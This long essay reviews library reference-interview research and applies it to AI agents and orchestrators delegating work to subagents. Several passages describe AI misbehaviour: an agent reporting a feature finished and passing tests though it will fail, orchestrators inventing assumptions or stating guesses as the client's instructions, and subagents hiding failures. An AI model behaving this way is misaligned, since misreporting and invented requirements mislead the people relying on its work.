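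A librarian can easily spoil a neutral question by adding a suggested answer. In "What would you like to know about antique dolls? Prices?", the last word turns an open question into a closed one. Ross and her colleagues advise against such examples because users tend to accept whatever the librarian offers. Lin is less strict, since someone who hasn't worked out what they need may find an open question hard to answer, and an example can get them thinking. Whenever an AI agent shows a question with a few ready-made options, it also risks users accepting whatever it offers.

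### Dewdney's experiment

Patricia Dewdney tested neutral questioning for her doctorate in 1986, with 24 reference librarians from three public libraries in Ontario. Eight learned neutral questioning, eight learned "microskills", and eight had no training. Microskills is a method from counsellor training that teaches general communication skills, mainly asking open questions. Dewdney recorded the librarians in 334 encounters with users, before and after the training, and 236 users filled in a questionnaire about the librarian and the answer. Expert raters looked for the skills in the transcripts.

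The training clearly changed what the librarians did. Those who had learned neutral questioning made more use of every skill they had practised. The microskills group made more use of two skills, and the control group didn't change. Dewdney considered this her most important result because it showed that librarians could use workshop skills at a real reference desk.

The effect on users is harder to interpret. Users rated the neutral questioning group's answers as significantly more helpful than those of the other two groups. But Lin points out that this group's answers were no more helpful after the training than before it. Users' ratings of the control group fell significantly. Perhaps everyone's work became harder in the second period, and neutral questioning kept the ratings of the librarians who used it from falling. The groups may also have differed from the start, or a couple of untrained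 librarians may have done unusually poorly in that period.

The study was too small to settle this. The 236 questionnaires come to about ten per librarian, roughly five before the training and five after. Ratings were also high from the beginning, and Dewdney suggested that a moderate change in how a librarian talks may not affect users who are already very pleased. Pellegrino had a similar problem with chat users, whose satisfaction made it hard to see whether open questions had helped.

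Her experiment is more informative than the Maryland surveys in one respect, because it compared two ways of asking instead of testing a set of good habits together. It gives good evidence that people can learn to ask neutral questions. The evidence that neutral questions get better results than ordinary open ones is much weaker, so anyone who builds neutral questions into an AI agent should test them against a plain "Can you tell me more?"

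### Asking for reasons without asking why

Librarians are often told not to ask, "Why do you want this?", even though neutral questions are often about people's reasons and asking directly might seem to save time. Dewdney and Michell (1997), in *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview*, explain the problem using speech act theory, which studies what people do by saying things. A "why" question can be a request for information or a demand for justification, as when a parent asks a child why she wants a third biscuit. Someone who has asked for ten years of birth rates and hears "Why do you want them?" can't be sure which it is. *Real Questions, Real Needs* (2005), a blogger's summary of the article, mentions "None of your business" as a reply.

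People who take no offence may still think the librarian is asking why they came to this desk, or may give a true but useless reason, such as "It's for a course."

Dewdney and Michell recommend giving the user some context as well as asking neutral questions. Many people don't realise they are in an interview, so a question about their purpose seems unexpected. The librarian can deal with the topic first and then explain how knowing the purpose would help: "If you can tell me a little about what you're working on, I may be able to find something that suits it better." Because this is a statement rather than a question, the user can ignore it without being rude.

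When the subject is sensitive, the librarian can describe what other people want to know. For example, the librarian might tell someone who wants information about HIV tests that some people want to compare how reliable the tests are, while others want to know when to use each one or where to get it. The user can then say what they want to know without revealing anything about their own health. This is close to a closed question, but the privacy seems worth the loss of openness here.

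When the user's first reason doesn't help the search, Dewdney and Michell suggest asking how that would help, which they call "help chaining". In their example, a user wants material on earthquakes. The librarian asks how it would help, and the user says it would show whether China has had earthquakes. Asked how knowing that would help, the user explains that they have to write a report on a natural disaster in some country. A librarian who stopped at the first reply would have looked for earthquakes in China, though a flood in Peru might have done just as well. One more question would probably have revealed only that the user wanted to pass the course, so the librarian has to notice when an answer is specific enough to search with.

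Users can misread an AI agent's "Why do you need this?" in the same way, and a written question has no friendly tone of voice to correct the impression. "Who will use the export, and what for?" is much less likely to sound like an accusation.

### When the request itself has gone wrong

All these questions assume that the user's words roughly match what the user has in mind. Dewdney and Michell (1996), in *Oranges and peaches*, studied requests where this breaks down. They had a collection of several hundred "reference interviews gone wrong", and took their examples mainly from workshop participants' reports and from 26 interviews with experienced staff. They sorted what they called ill-formed queries into four kinds:

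1. In a **no-harm-done accident**, the librarian knows that something is wrong and asks at once. A librarian who catches only the first name of the comic character Billy Bunter says "Billy?" and the user repeats the surname.
2. In an **unrecognised accident on the librarian's side**, the user speaks correctly but the librarian understands something else. One librarian heard a request for books on how to write a will as a request for books on how to ride a whale. Others confused whales with Wales, and house plants with house plans.
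3. In a **secondhand accident**, the user has already misheard or misunderstood someone and repeats the mistake faithfully. A child asked about "the ankle-less horse", which turned out to be a dinosaur, the ankylosaurus.
4. In a **creative reconstruction**, the user once had the right words but remembers only their meaning. Someone who wanted Stephen King's novel *Pet Sematary* asked for "Animal Graveyard".

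The title comes from a secondhand accident in which a student asks a librarian for a book called *Oranges and Peaches*. The catalogue doesn't have it, so the librarian asks for the author. The student can only offer "Charles somebody", and the librarian sends him back to his instructor for a surname. The student loses his temper and says the library must have hundreds of copies, because his professor called it the "Bible of evolution". The librarian then realises that he wants *On the Origin of Species*.

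The story came from an internet newsgroup for librarians and circulated in several versions, so somebody may have embellished it. It is still a good illustration, because the librarian asked about the title and author, the two things the student had wrong or didn't know. He gave the useful clue only because he was angry. He would probably have given it sooner if the librarian had asked where he had heard of the book.

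For the second kind of accident, Dewdney and Michell recommend repeating the request and adding an open question. A user who hears "Yes, we have quite a large section on house plans" can then correct "plans" to "plants." This doesn't work for a secondhand accident. If the librarian asks "*Oranges and Peaches*?", the student says yes, because that is what he wrote down. An AI agent that states its assumption and proceeds has the same weakness, since a client who has misunderstood the auditor will approve an assumption based on the same misunderstanding.

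Asking users what their words mean doesn't work either, but people who can't explain a request can often say where they got it. When a library technician asked a user "What is Dart's Child?", the user replied that if they knew, they wouldn't be asking. The technician then asked where they had heard the phrase. The user had heard it in an anthropology lecture, which was enough to lead the technician to Raymond Dart and the fossil skull usually known as the Taung child.

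Dewdney and Michell did not set out to measure how common each kind was, and most of their examples are conversations recalled by librarians. The mix would certainly differ for an AI agent that reads typed requests. Spelling distinguishes whales from Wales, and a language model can connect "Animal Graveyard" with *Pet Sematary* more easily than a catalogue that matches words. But typing doesn't correct a secondhand mistake, and may hide it, because an odd phrase looks more deliberate in writing than it sounds when spoken hesitantly.

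Some libraries had begun to put less qualified staff at the front desk and pass only the difficult questions to professional librarians. Dewdney and Michell objected that this assumes people can recognise a difficult question. "Do you have *Oranges and Peaches*?" sounds like one of the easiest questions a library gets. A company makes the same assumption when it sends simple-looking requests to a cheaper AI model and keeps its best model for the hard ones.

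## What happened to the interview when reference moved to e-mail and chat

Students training to be librarians at the University of Western Ontario had to visit a library, ask a question that interested them and write down what happened step by step, so that they would learn how it feels to be a library user. Their accounts also proved useful for research, and the exercise grew into a project called the Library Visit Study. Nilsen (2004), in *The Library Visit Study*, compared 261 visits that students made to reference desks between 1991 and 2000 with the first 42 requests that students sent by e-mail or chat, in early 2003.

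At the desks, staff interviewed the user in 129 of the 261 visits, or 49 percent, by a generous definition of an interview. The researchers counted a visit if any member of staff, at any point, asked a single question meant to find out more about the need, or repeated the user's key words and paused. They did not count "Do you know how to use the catalogue?"

Two students never got a reply to their e-mails, which left 40 completed online requests. Staff interviewed the user in eight of them, or 20 percent. When the project had collected 85 online visits, Nilsen and Ross (2006) still found interviews in only 20 percent and wrote in *Evaluating Virtual Reference from the Users' Perspective* that the interview "has almost disappeared".

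The 20 percent figure combines very different results for chat and e-mail. Of the 40 students in the early collection, 15 used chat, and librarians interviewed eight of them. That is 53 percent, slightly higher than the 49 percent at a desk. The other 25 students used e-mail, and none of them was interviewed. (Nilsen's conclusion gives 20 percent as the share of chats, but it is the share of all 40 requests.) Fifteen chats are too few for a reliable percentage, and in the larger collection the share for chat was 40 percent. Even so, most of the drop from 49 to 20 percent came from e-mail.

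### Why e-mail librarians don't ask

A librarian at a desk can ask a clarifying question in a few seconds. By e-mail, the user may not see the question until the next day, and the librarian then has to return to the request. The librarian can avoid this delay by answering the request as written. An AI agent whose client has gone home faces the same delay and can also avoid it by building exactly what the request describes.

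Perhaps librarians also have less to ask about by e-mail, because people explain more in an e-mail. Mawhinney and Hervieux, in *Dissonance between Perceptions and Use of Virtual Reference Methods*, report interviews with 14 library users at McGill University in Montreal. One student said she chose e-mail when she had a lot of information to give and wanted to be precise. In general, these users thought e-mail was for complicated questions and chat was for simple ones.

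The researchers also read 250 chats, 250 e-mails and 250 text-message exchanges from 2018 and 2019. Librarians asked at least one question about the user's need in fewer than half of the chats, and in far fewer of the e-mails and texts. The association between the medium and whether librarians asked was moderately strong (Cramér's V = 0.43, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one). Librarians had also rarely asked by e-mail in the first results from Ontario, fifteen years earlier.

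Delay can't explain why librarians asked so few clarifying questions by text, because texts arrive almost at once. But many texts were about opening hours or printing, so there was little to clarify. Easy requests don't explain the lack of questions by e-mail. On a six-point scale of the effort and skill a request takes, 17 percent of the e-mails scored four or higher, compared with 24 percent of the chats and 6 percent of the texts. The real gap between e-mail and chat may be smaller, because the researchers scored the whole exchange, and a librarian who asks more questions can make a request look harder. So when people save their complicated questions for e-mail, the librarian is unlikely to ask them anything back.

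It is less clear that this makes the answers worse. Nilsen mentions a test by Kaske and Arnold, who put 12 questions to the e-mail and chat services of 36 libraries. The e-mail services answered 59.8 percent correctly and the chat services 54.8 percent. But test questions with a known answer probably leave little to clarify, so the test is weak evidence about requests like the one for *Aviation Week*.

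### Three failures and an early exit

Students who visited physical desks and said they would not go back to the same librarian, or weren't sure, tended to describe three problems. One was that the librarian had skipped the interview and taken the request at face value. Patrick Wilson had defended this as a considered rule, but here it seems to have been mostly habit.

Another was what the researchers call an unmonitored referral, in which the librarian sends the user to a source and never finds out whether it helped. At a desk, the librarian usually writes down a call number and tells the user to browse, while online the librarian sends a list of links. Nilsen found unmonitored referrals in 37 percent of the desk visits and 28 percent of the online ones. The online figure may be too low, because the researchers assumed that a librarian who wrote "Here's a good site" had checked it.

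The last problem was that librarians often didn't follow up. They asked a follow-up question, or invited the user to come back for more help, in 36 percent of the desk visits and 30 percent of the online ones. (The table in Nilsen's article labels these figures "lack of follow-up", but the text treats them as the share who did follow up, and earlier results from the project agree with the text.) Automatic messages inviting the user to use the service again did not count, since they were unrelated to the conversation and often appeared after the librarian had logged off. E-mail librarians often ended with "Hope this helps!", which, as Nilsen points out, doesn't encourage users to write back if the answer didn't help.

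Together, these habits can become a way of getting rid of the user. In 1998 Catherine Ross and Patricia Dewdney, who published the findings of the project's first phase, described ten tactics librarians use to end an encounter without having helped, which they called negative closure. A librarian might point to some general reference books in a way that implies no more help is available, or say at once that the library won't have anything on the subject. Ross and Dewdney linked this to burnout, with a librarian overwhelmed by questions starting to hand them back. A library student in New Zealand who did a similar exercise was walking back with another question when the librarian saw her coming and went into the staff room.

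An unmonitored referral is especially useful for this because it looks like help. The user leaves with a call number, the librarian can count the question as answered, and the failure happens later, at the shelves. An AI agent can do much the same by reporting that the export button is finished and passes its tests, when the client will discover the problem only after the auditor sends the file back.

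In chat, a librarian can leave before the user has finished asking questions. Logan, Barrett and Pagotto (2019), in *Dissatisfaction in Chat Reference Users*, studied 473 chats from a service that Ontario's university libraries share, using surveys that users filled in at the end. One user complained that the librarian had left before there was time to ask anything else. The odds of dissatisfaction were less than half as high when both sides had acknowledged that the chat was ending. Telling users that the library couldn't do what they wanted made no clear difference once the researchers had allowed for other things the librarian did. They suspect this is because a definite no leaves people free to try something else.

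### What librarians asked in 592 chats

Radford and Connaway had developed their scheme for classifying clarification as part of a larger project. In a study published in 2011, they and three colleagues randomly sampled 850 of the more than 650,000 chats that took place between 2004 and 2006 on QuestionPoint, a round-the-clock service run jointly by over a thousand libraries. They excluded 258 chats that gave no opportunity to clarify anything, for instance because the connection failed. Librarians clarified the request in 436 of the remaining 592 chats, or 74 percent. Nothing needed clarifying in another 24. In the other 132, or 22 percent, the request needed clarifying but the librarian didn't clarify it.

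This looks far better than the 40 percent that Nilsen and Ross found for chat, but part of the difference is probably due to how the studies counted. The scheme treats "Does this answer your question?" as a kind of clarification, while the Library Visit Study counted follow-up questions separately. A librarian who asked nothing until the end could therefore count as having clarified. Librarians asked a follow-up question in 219 chats, which the researchers describe as half. That is half of the 436 chats with clarification, but 37 percent of all 592, almost exactly the rate at the Canadian desks.

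About two thirds of the librarians' 854 questions were closed. The share of open questions was still much higher than in the 1978 study that Lin cites, where only 8 percent were clearly open, though the two groups of researchers may have classified questions differently. Open and closed questions can be hard to tell apart in chat. One user replied "Ok" when a librarian wrote, "Can I ask what grade level this is for", and explained that the answer would help in finding something neither too technical nor too easy.

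Librarians most often asked about the topic, in 45 percent of the chats where they clarified. In 31 percent they asked about the user's background, such as their location or when a paper was due, and in 20 percent they asked where the user had already looked. The scheme has no separate heading for what the user wants the information for, so the results don't show how often librarians asked the question that Taylor's interviewees cared about most. The researchers also tried to work out whether each request was the user's own or an imposed query. They found imposed queries in at least a quarter of the chats and couldn't tell in 46 percent.

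More than half of the librarians' clarification came before they started searching. Users offered information without being asked in 23 percent of the chats, mostly during the search. The researchers suggest that some users saw the librarian going wrong, or opened a link and found it wasn't what they wanted. When a librarian asked one user about the John Stevens who was chief engineer of the Panama Canal, the user replied that it was John Stevens III, the father of American railroads.

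So a person who can't describe a need in advance may still recognise a wrong answer. The client who wanted an export button might not mention the auditor until they saw a first version of the spreadsheet. But this works only if the person is there to see the attempt and understands enough of it to object.

One user asked whether "a 15 year old can start diving classes now." The librarian searched for several minutes and reported that scuba lessons start between the ages of 12 and 16, adding that this sounded right to a fellow diver. The user had meant "driving" and left out a letter. After waiting for a second answer, the user logged off abruptly.

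The researchers point out that the librarian could have asked, "Do you mean scuba diving or sky diving?" Neither option was right, but the user would have noticed the mistake immediately, as Taylor's man with the contact terminals did. The request also contained a hint, since many Americans start learning to drive at about 15. The librarian knew a lot about diving, which probably made the literal reading seem more natural than it was.

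### Did clarifying make the answers more accurate?

To find out whether clarification led to better answers, the researchers picked 180 chats with factual questions they could check, and could use 134. Librarians had answered 98 correctly. They had clarified the request in 72 of those 98 (73 percent), but not in 21 (21 percent). The other five needed no clarification. The researchers compared the 73 percent with the 21 percent and concluded that clarifying questions had considerably improved accuracy.

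This comparison doesn't support the conclusion. It shows how many of the correct answers followed clarification, but librarians clarified most requests anyway, so most answers of any kind followed clarification. Of the 36 wrong answers, 24 did, which is 67 percent. The useful comparison is between the chats in which librarians clarified and those in which they didn't:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total | Share correct |
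|---|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian clarified | 72 | 24 | 96 | 75% |
| Librarian did not clarify | 21 | 12 | 33 | 64% |
| Nothing needed clarifying | 5 | 0 | 5 | 100% |

The article gives every number in the "correct" column and the 24 wrong answers after clarification. That leaves 12 wrong answers (134 − 98 − 24 = 12), which the table places in the middle row by assumption. If some belong in the bottom row, the middle row's share of correct answers would be higher. Combining the two lower rows avoids the assumption and gives 26 correct answers out of 38, or 68 percent.

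Correct answers were therefore about 11 percentage points more common in chats with clarification, or about 7 if the lower rows are combined. Either difference is far smaller than one would expect from the gap between 73 and 21. The middle row has only 33 chats, so four more correct answers there would have eliminated the 11-point difference. If clarifying made no difference, a gap of 11 points or more would turn up by chance about one time in five.

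The comparison also doesn't account for how hard the requests were. Asking may have helped more than the table shows if librarians asked more about difficult requests, or less if careful librarians both asked more and searched better. A follow-up question also counts as clarification, so some of the 96 librarians may have asked nothing until after they sent the answer.

The figures cast doubt on the claim from Maryland that librarians who made no attempt to find out more were almost never right. In these chats, such librarians were right nearly two times out of three. But the questions they were asked all had factual answers that were easy to look up. So clarifying questions from an AI agent probably help a little with simple requests. The chats don't show how much they help when the request is for the wrong thing.

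### Whether users mind being asked

In 2003 Matthew Marsteller and Danianne Mizzy looked for signs that chat users disliked being asked questions, and found negative reactions in only 5 of 270 chats. Librarians often assumed that chat users were in too much of a hurry for an interview. At Texas A&M University, researchers who read 1,435 chats did find that 805 of the users said or implied that they were in a hurry, but someone in a hurry doesn't necessarily object to a question that might save time.

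Annoyance may not show in a transcript, because a user who is fed up may answer politely or just leave. Nervousness doesn't show either. One of Nilsen's students felt panicky while typing and was afraid that the librarian would lose patience. Users and librarians may each have been hurrying for the sake of the other, who would have been happy to wait.

In the Ontario survey, however, the odds that a user was dissatisfied were about twice as high when the librarian had asked a clarifying question. Logan and colleagues compared 256 chats whose users gave only favourable answers with 217 whose users gave at least one neutral or unfavourable answer, which they counted as dissatisfied. Their estimate held constant ten other things a librarian might do. If 12 percent of users would be dissatisfied without a question, doubling the odds would raise that to about 21 percent.

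The questions themselves may not have annoyed people. A vague or difficult request makes a librarian more likely to ask questions and less likely to find the answer, and the analysis did not account for how difficult the requests were. Together, the 11 behaviours predicted satisfaction only moderately well, classifying 68.5 percent of the chats correctly, compared with 54 percent for guessing "satisfied" every time.

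Still, this effect is much larger than one would expect from five bad reactions in 270 chats, and some of it may be real. Logan and colleagues think that users want to be understood but don't want to spend time explaining themselves, which is slow in chat. But they advise librarians to keep asking questions, because there is often no other way to find out what the user needs.

The users' comments suggest that some questions are more irritating than others. One dissatisfied user felt they had given the librarian enough information and still hadn't been understood. A student in New Zealand had a similar complaint about a librarian at a desk, who asked only whether she wanted the Middle Ages when she had more or less just said so. An AI agent can avoid this mistake fairly easily by rereading the request and any attached files before it asks.

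## Requests made on behalf of someone else

An AI agent can reread a request before asking about it, but rereading won't help much if the person who sent the request is passing on somebody else's question. Gross (2001), in *Imposed information seeking in public libraries and school library media centres*, calls such a question an imposed query. It starts with the imposer, who wants to know something and asks another person to find out. That person, the messenger, decides what the question means and takes it to a librarian. (Gross's own word for the messenger is "agent", though she means a human being.)

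The question can change at each step. In Taylor's terms, the imposer may have compromised it by asking for what the messenger seems able to get, and the messenger may compromise it again to suit the library. The reason for the question is even easier to lose. For example, a manager deciding whether to renew a supplier's contract might send her assistant for figures on coffee prices without mentioning the contract.

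If the librarian asks the assistant, "What do you want them for?", he can truthfully answer that they are for his manager, or he may guess that she is writing a report. The guess does more harm, because the librarian will then look for something suitable for a report. The follow-up question has the same weakness, because the assistant can tell whether the librarian has found coffee prices, but only the manager can tell whether they help her decide about the contract.

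In other work, Gross advised librarians to find out first whether a question is imposed, because the usual advice on interviewing assumes that the person at the desk thought of the question. Most people can easily say whether they are asking for someone else. When a survey asked library users who they were collecting information for, only 1 percent didn't understand the question. If the question is imposed, the librarian can ask about things the messenger knows, such as what the manager said, what she is working on and whether she could come to the phone.

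### How common imposed queries are

That survey covered adults who asked questions at the reference desks of 13 public libraries in California. Of the 1,107 respondents, 74 percent wanted the information for themselves and 25 percent wanted it for someone else. Of the questions asked for someone else, 35 percent were for children, 16 percent each for spouses and instructors, and 12 percent for employers.

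The survey left out 677 questions from minors, many of whom probably came with school assignments. Gross calculates that if teachers had assigned a third of those questions, instructors would account for 54 percent of the imposed queries instead of 16. On the same assumption, imposed queries would rise only from 25 to about 28 percent of all questions.

Gross had also studied three elementary schools, where 32 to 43 percent of library loans were for imposed queries. The youngest children borrowed almost entirely for themselves, while up to half of the oldest children's loans were for someone else's question.

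In the 592 QuestionPoint chats, 26 percent of the queries were imposed and 29 percent were the user's own. The researchers couldn't classify the other 46 percent because the librarian hadn't asked and the user hadn't said. Nearly half of the queries they could classify were imposed. The 26 percent figure is close to the California survey's, but this is probably a coincidence, because 94 percent of the imposed queries in the chats were school assignments and the survey excluded schoolchildren.

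A question can also pass through two people before it reaches the librarian. Gross calls it a double imposed query when a parent goes to the library for a child who has an assignment. A parent who has never heard the word "ankylosaurus" could easily ask for "the ankle-less horse". Teachers usually know the answer already and want to see whether the student can find it, so the librarian needs to know which answer the teacher will accept.

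### The vice president's messenger

One of the librarians Taylor interviewed described a competent researcher whom a vice president had sent to the library with a question. Such a request is harder to recognize as someone else's than a child's homework question, because the researcher often comes with questions of his own. He may not know the background to the vice president's question, so the librarian has to make educated guesses based on their own knowledge of the company and its people.

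Another interviewee said that people who ask about something outside their own field have probably had to give an opinion on it, and they want a short review rather than a full search.

When a vice president sends a researcher to the library with a request, Taylor wrote, the librarian must somehow bring the vice president into the conversation without damaging the researcher's reputation. Going straight to the vice president might suggest that the researcher had failed to understand a simple errand. Taylor doesn't explain how to avoid this, but the librarian could give the researcher a short question to take back, such as whether the vice president wants the latest figures or the trend over ten years.

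### Managers and sales staff who speak for customers

In software companies too, managers or sales staff often tell developers what customers want. Keil and Carmel (1995), in *Customer-Developer Links in Software Development*, counted the ways customers and developers exchanged information, such as interviews, workshops and telephone support lines, and called them customer-developer links. A link is direct if customers and developers deal with each other, and indirect if somebody stands between them or takes the customer's place.

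In 1994, researchers visited 17 companies and asked a manager at each to choose one relatively successful project and one relatively unsuccessful one. Fourteen companies provided a complete pair. The more successful projects used an average of 5.4 links, compared with 3.2 for the less successful ones. The more successful project had more links in 11 of the 14 pairs. Ten of the 14 less successful projects had one direct link or none.

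This last figure is the most relevant, but Keil and Carmel don't give the corresponding figure for the more successful projects. The averages of 5.4 and 3.2 combine direct and indirect links, so they don't show that talking to customers directly made projects more successful. The managers also knew how each project had turned out. Keil and Carmel noticed that managers tended to rate links lower when a project had gone badly, and the same tendency may have led managers to blame intermediaries for failures that had other causes.

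The individual cases are more convincing because they show what the messengers didn't know or couldn't pass on. A manufacturer was closing shipping facilities and wanted to keep this secret from the workers, so the developers could discuss the new distribution system only with supervisors. The people who would use it couldn't point out what was missing. At another company, the marketing staff insisted on defining the product themselves, and offered to change its objectives when the development manager objected that the product wouldn't meet them.

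Talking to the real user didn't always help, however. A hotel chain was building a system to manage its annual conference, and the employee who would use it came to most of the meetings. But she had only followed the instructions of a consultant who ran the conference the year before, so the developers had to get the requirements from him. The finished system didn't satisfy the customer.

Some messengers were also very good. Managers of successful packaged software projects rated support lines, an indirect link to customers, 4.3 out of 5 on average, higher than interviews with customers. They rated marketing and sales 2.8. Support staff dealt with customers' problems every day, and at some companies they worked so closely with the developers that managers regarded them as part of the team. A messenger's usefulness probably depends on how much they know about the users' work and how much of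 that knowledge reaches the developers.

### When the messenger is an AI agent

When an AI agent, often called an orchestrator, divides a task among subagents, it gives each of them an imposed query. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system in which a subagent can't see the orchestrator's conversation and has only the instructions, notes and files it receives. *SemaClaw* (2026) points out that such an arrangement depends on how well the orchestrator words the task.

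Suppose the orchestrator tells a subagent to write code that saves the current screen as a spreadsheet. The client asked only for an "export button", but the subagent can't see that request. If the subagent asks what the file is for, the orchestrator has to ask the client, admit it doesn't know, or guess.

Many subagents don't ask clarifying questions. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classified failures in 1,642 records of work by seven multi-agent systems. Failing to ask for clarification was one of its 14 categories and accounted for 6.8 percent of the failures. That is probably an underestimate, because it is hard to tell from a record that an agent should have asked about something nobody mentioned. But the systems ran on models from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3, and newer models may ask more often.

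In some of the examples, asking didn't help. One agent reported that information was missing and received only an instruction to continue. Another agent, working with the music service Spotify, asked for an access token, but the system used the password instead.

In *AgentAsk*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 824 logs to see where messages between agents go wrong. They attributed 37 percent of the errors to wrong or garbled information that the next agent accepted as true, 29 percent to a missing detail, 27 percent to confusion about what a name or reference meant, and 7 percent to giving an agent work it wasn't suited to.

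They then trained a small module that checks each message, decides whether to ask a question and chooses which agent should answer it. The module improved accuracy by up to 4.69 percent on five benchmarks and added less than 10 percent to the time and cost. An agent in *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026) similarly works out what is missing and chooses which of several other agents to ask.

This can recover a detail that one agent knows and another needs, but if the client never mentioned the auditor, no agent can supply that detail. Lin and colleagues gave the module a point for a question if no further clarification was needed afterwards, and took one away if it was, so a confidently invented answer could earn the point as easily as a true one. The module also got a reward when the whole task succeeded, which should discourage invention, but only on tasks where somebody can check the result.

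### Answers that the messenger makes up

Orchestrators sometimes add false information before anyone asks them a question. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on lists of facts to look up, such as the years in which five books came out. Either a single agent searched the web itself, or an orchestrator passed the questions to subagents that could search. The subagents ran on the same model as the orchestrator and could send back only a final answer.

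The request was only for the release year of each title on a list. One title was *The Calamity Club*, a novel too recent to be in the model's training data. The orchestrator assumed it was a film and told the subagent to find the release year of the most notable film with that title. If the orchestrator had passed on only the title and the original question, the subagent could have searched without that mistaken assumption.

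Delegating the questions did little harm when the facts were old enough for the models to have learned them in training. The single agent got 77 percent right, the same as an orchestrator that had to delegate everything. On newer facts, the single agent got 75 percent right and that orchestrator got 66 percent. An orchestrator that could choose when to delegate did slightly worse, with 64 percent. GPT-5 had the largest drop, with its accuracy on economic growth figures for 2025 falling from 89 to 35 percent when it had to delegate.

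False additions explain only part of the difference. Some subagents couldn't open a web page and didn't report this to the orchestrator, which then sent them back to the same page. Orchestrators also rejected correct answers. When a subagent correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, the orchestrator rejected the date in favor of 2022. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. But delegation did the most harm when the orchestrator had the least knowledge of the subject, as one would expect with a messenger.

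A clarifying question can make this worse if whoever answers it would rather guess than admit ignorance. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, includes a task in which the agent asked which year the user meant. Four simulated users with different personalities all answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. The question was sensible, but the simulated users had no real need behind the request that they could check, so they seem to have picked a plausible year.

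An orchestrator can do the same when a subagent asks what the export is for. It might answer "for the client's own records", and the subagent would then have a false requirement that seems to come from the client. The manager's assistant would probably have said "I think it's for a report", and the librarian would have known from "I think" that this was a guess. A language model may state its guess as confidently as the client's actual instructions.

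A subagent can reduce the risk by asking the orchestrator something it can answer truthfully, such as "What exactly did the client write?" Similarly, asking a library user where they had heard the phrase "Dart's Child" worked even though they couldn't explain it. If the client's message doesn't mention a purpose, the subagent at least learns that nobody has said what the file is for.

The subagent also needs permission to leave a question unanswered. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that instructions to subagents explain when to stop and report uncertainty. The orchestrator can then pass the question to the client, though *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) notes that it may have to wait behind questions from other agents.

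The client may also be asking on someone else's behalf. An employee who passes on a manager's request for the export button could be embarrassed if the agent wrote to the manager directly. The agent could instead write a question for the employee to forward, such as "Which months should the file cover, and how should it be laid out?"

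## How analysts' questions change what clients say: experiments on prompts, stopping and memory

Even when analysts ask someone who knows the answer, the wording of the question affects how much that person remembers and how accurately. Glenn Browne, an information systems researcher at Texas Tech University, and several colleagues studied both effects in experiments. Browne also studied how analysts decide they have asked enough.

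### Three sets of questions about a grocery shop

In *An Empirical Investigation of User Requirements Elicitation*, Browne and Rogich (2001) compared three sets of prompts, their term for questions that help someone remember. None of the prompts mentioned a particular kind of software, so an analyst could use them in any project.

One set used the words "who", "what", "when", "where", "how" and "why", as in "Who uses the system?" Another set, called semantic, was based on a theory of how people organise what they know. A semantic question might be, "What has to happen before an order can leave the shop?" Browne and Rogich wrote the remaining set, the task prompts, themselves. These cover the system's goals, the steps in using it and the information it needs, as in "What information must the customer supply?" Some also cover what could go wrong.

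Rogich and Browne (1998), in *Directed Questions for Structured Interviews in Requirements Determination*, give detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. They asked 45 adults who used computers at work what an online grocery shop should do, randomly assigning 15 to each set of questions. Such shops were rare at the time, so few participants would have thought about this before. Neither the interviewer nor the person who counted the requirements in the transcripts knew what the researchers expected to find.

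| Average per person | Who, what, when | Semantic | Task prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 30.8 | 40.9 | 66.3 |
| General topics | 7.1 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| Detailed topics | 3.1 | 6.2 | 19.3 |

The task prompts drew out more than twice as many requirements as the who-and-what questions, and much of the gain was in detail. The difference in general topics was small enough that it could be due to chance. All three groups tended to emphasise the same topics, so Rogich and Browne concluded that an analyst could use the task prompts alone.

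That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the topics were very broad. One of Browne and Rogich's topics was "stakeholders", which would cover a client's answer whether it mentioned only the sales team or the auditor. So the experiment shows that task prompts get people to say more, but not that they bring out the one fact that changes the whole request.

### Why specific prompts help people remember

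When an analyst asks "Who uses the system?", clients have to search their memory without much help, and many will stop after the first few answers they think of. Asking what information a customer must supply directs them to a particular part of the work, where one detail reminds them of another.

Snell-Siddle repeated the experiment in New Zealand for a master's thesis, *User Requirements Elicitation* (2002), which explains how the other task prompts work. Asking why people might not want to use the system makes clients argue against their own idea, which counters overconfidence. Asking for a summary helps because nobody can keep a long list of wishes in mind. Asking for a story about someone having trouble gets clients to mention exceptions.

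Snell-Siddle interviewed 16 managers at a college that was supposedly planning an online personnel system. When she asked one group about situations in which employees would have a problem, a manager thought of staff who were "in the hills doing forestry" without a computer. Another pointed out that people who need bereavement leave may not be at work to request it. One of her questions to the other group, "When would they use the system?", seems unlikely to have prompted either answer.

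She reports an average of 70 requirements from the eight managers who answered task prompts and 55 from the eight who answered who-and-what questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the 70 is probably a mistake. Her averages for the four types of requirement add up to 83, which is also what her total of 662 requirements gives when divided by eight. An average of 70 would need a total of 562, exactly 100 fewer, so one manager's score may have been mistyped. The real difference was probably larger than she thought, though still uncertain with only eight people in each group. The extra requirements didn't come from longer conversations, since both groups' interviews averaged 35 minutes.

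Jan (2016), in *Effect of Prompting Techniques and Learning Styles on Requirements Elicitation*, gave the prompts as a written questionnaire to 97 computer science students in North Dakota, who described a simple game that their class might develop. Students who got task prompts wrote an average of 13.5 requirements about the project's goals, compared with 2.3 for those who got who-and-what questions. The students with task prompts also gave more requirements about tasks and information, but not about processes.

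Jan's task questionnaire had 24 questions and the who-and-what questionnaire had 16, so some of the difference comes from asking more, but that can hardly explain a sixfold difference in goals. Half of the students with who-and-what questions complained that they were confusing, compared with 27 percent of the others. This is easy to understand with questions such as "Where are they affected?", which doesn't specify by what. The students were making up a game rather than recalling how a business works, so the experiment is better evidence about having ideas than about remembering.

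None of these experiments checked whether the requirements were right. Browne and Rogich treated more information as better because any piece of it could turn out to be a requirement. But clients may also make something up to answer a question, and a team that builds it will have wasted its time. Jan suggests sending clients a summary of their answers and asking whether it is accurate, which would at least catch the analyst's misunderstandings.

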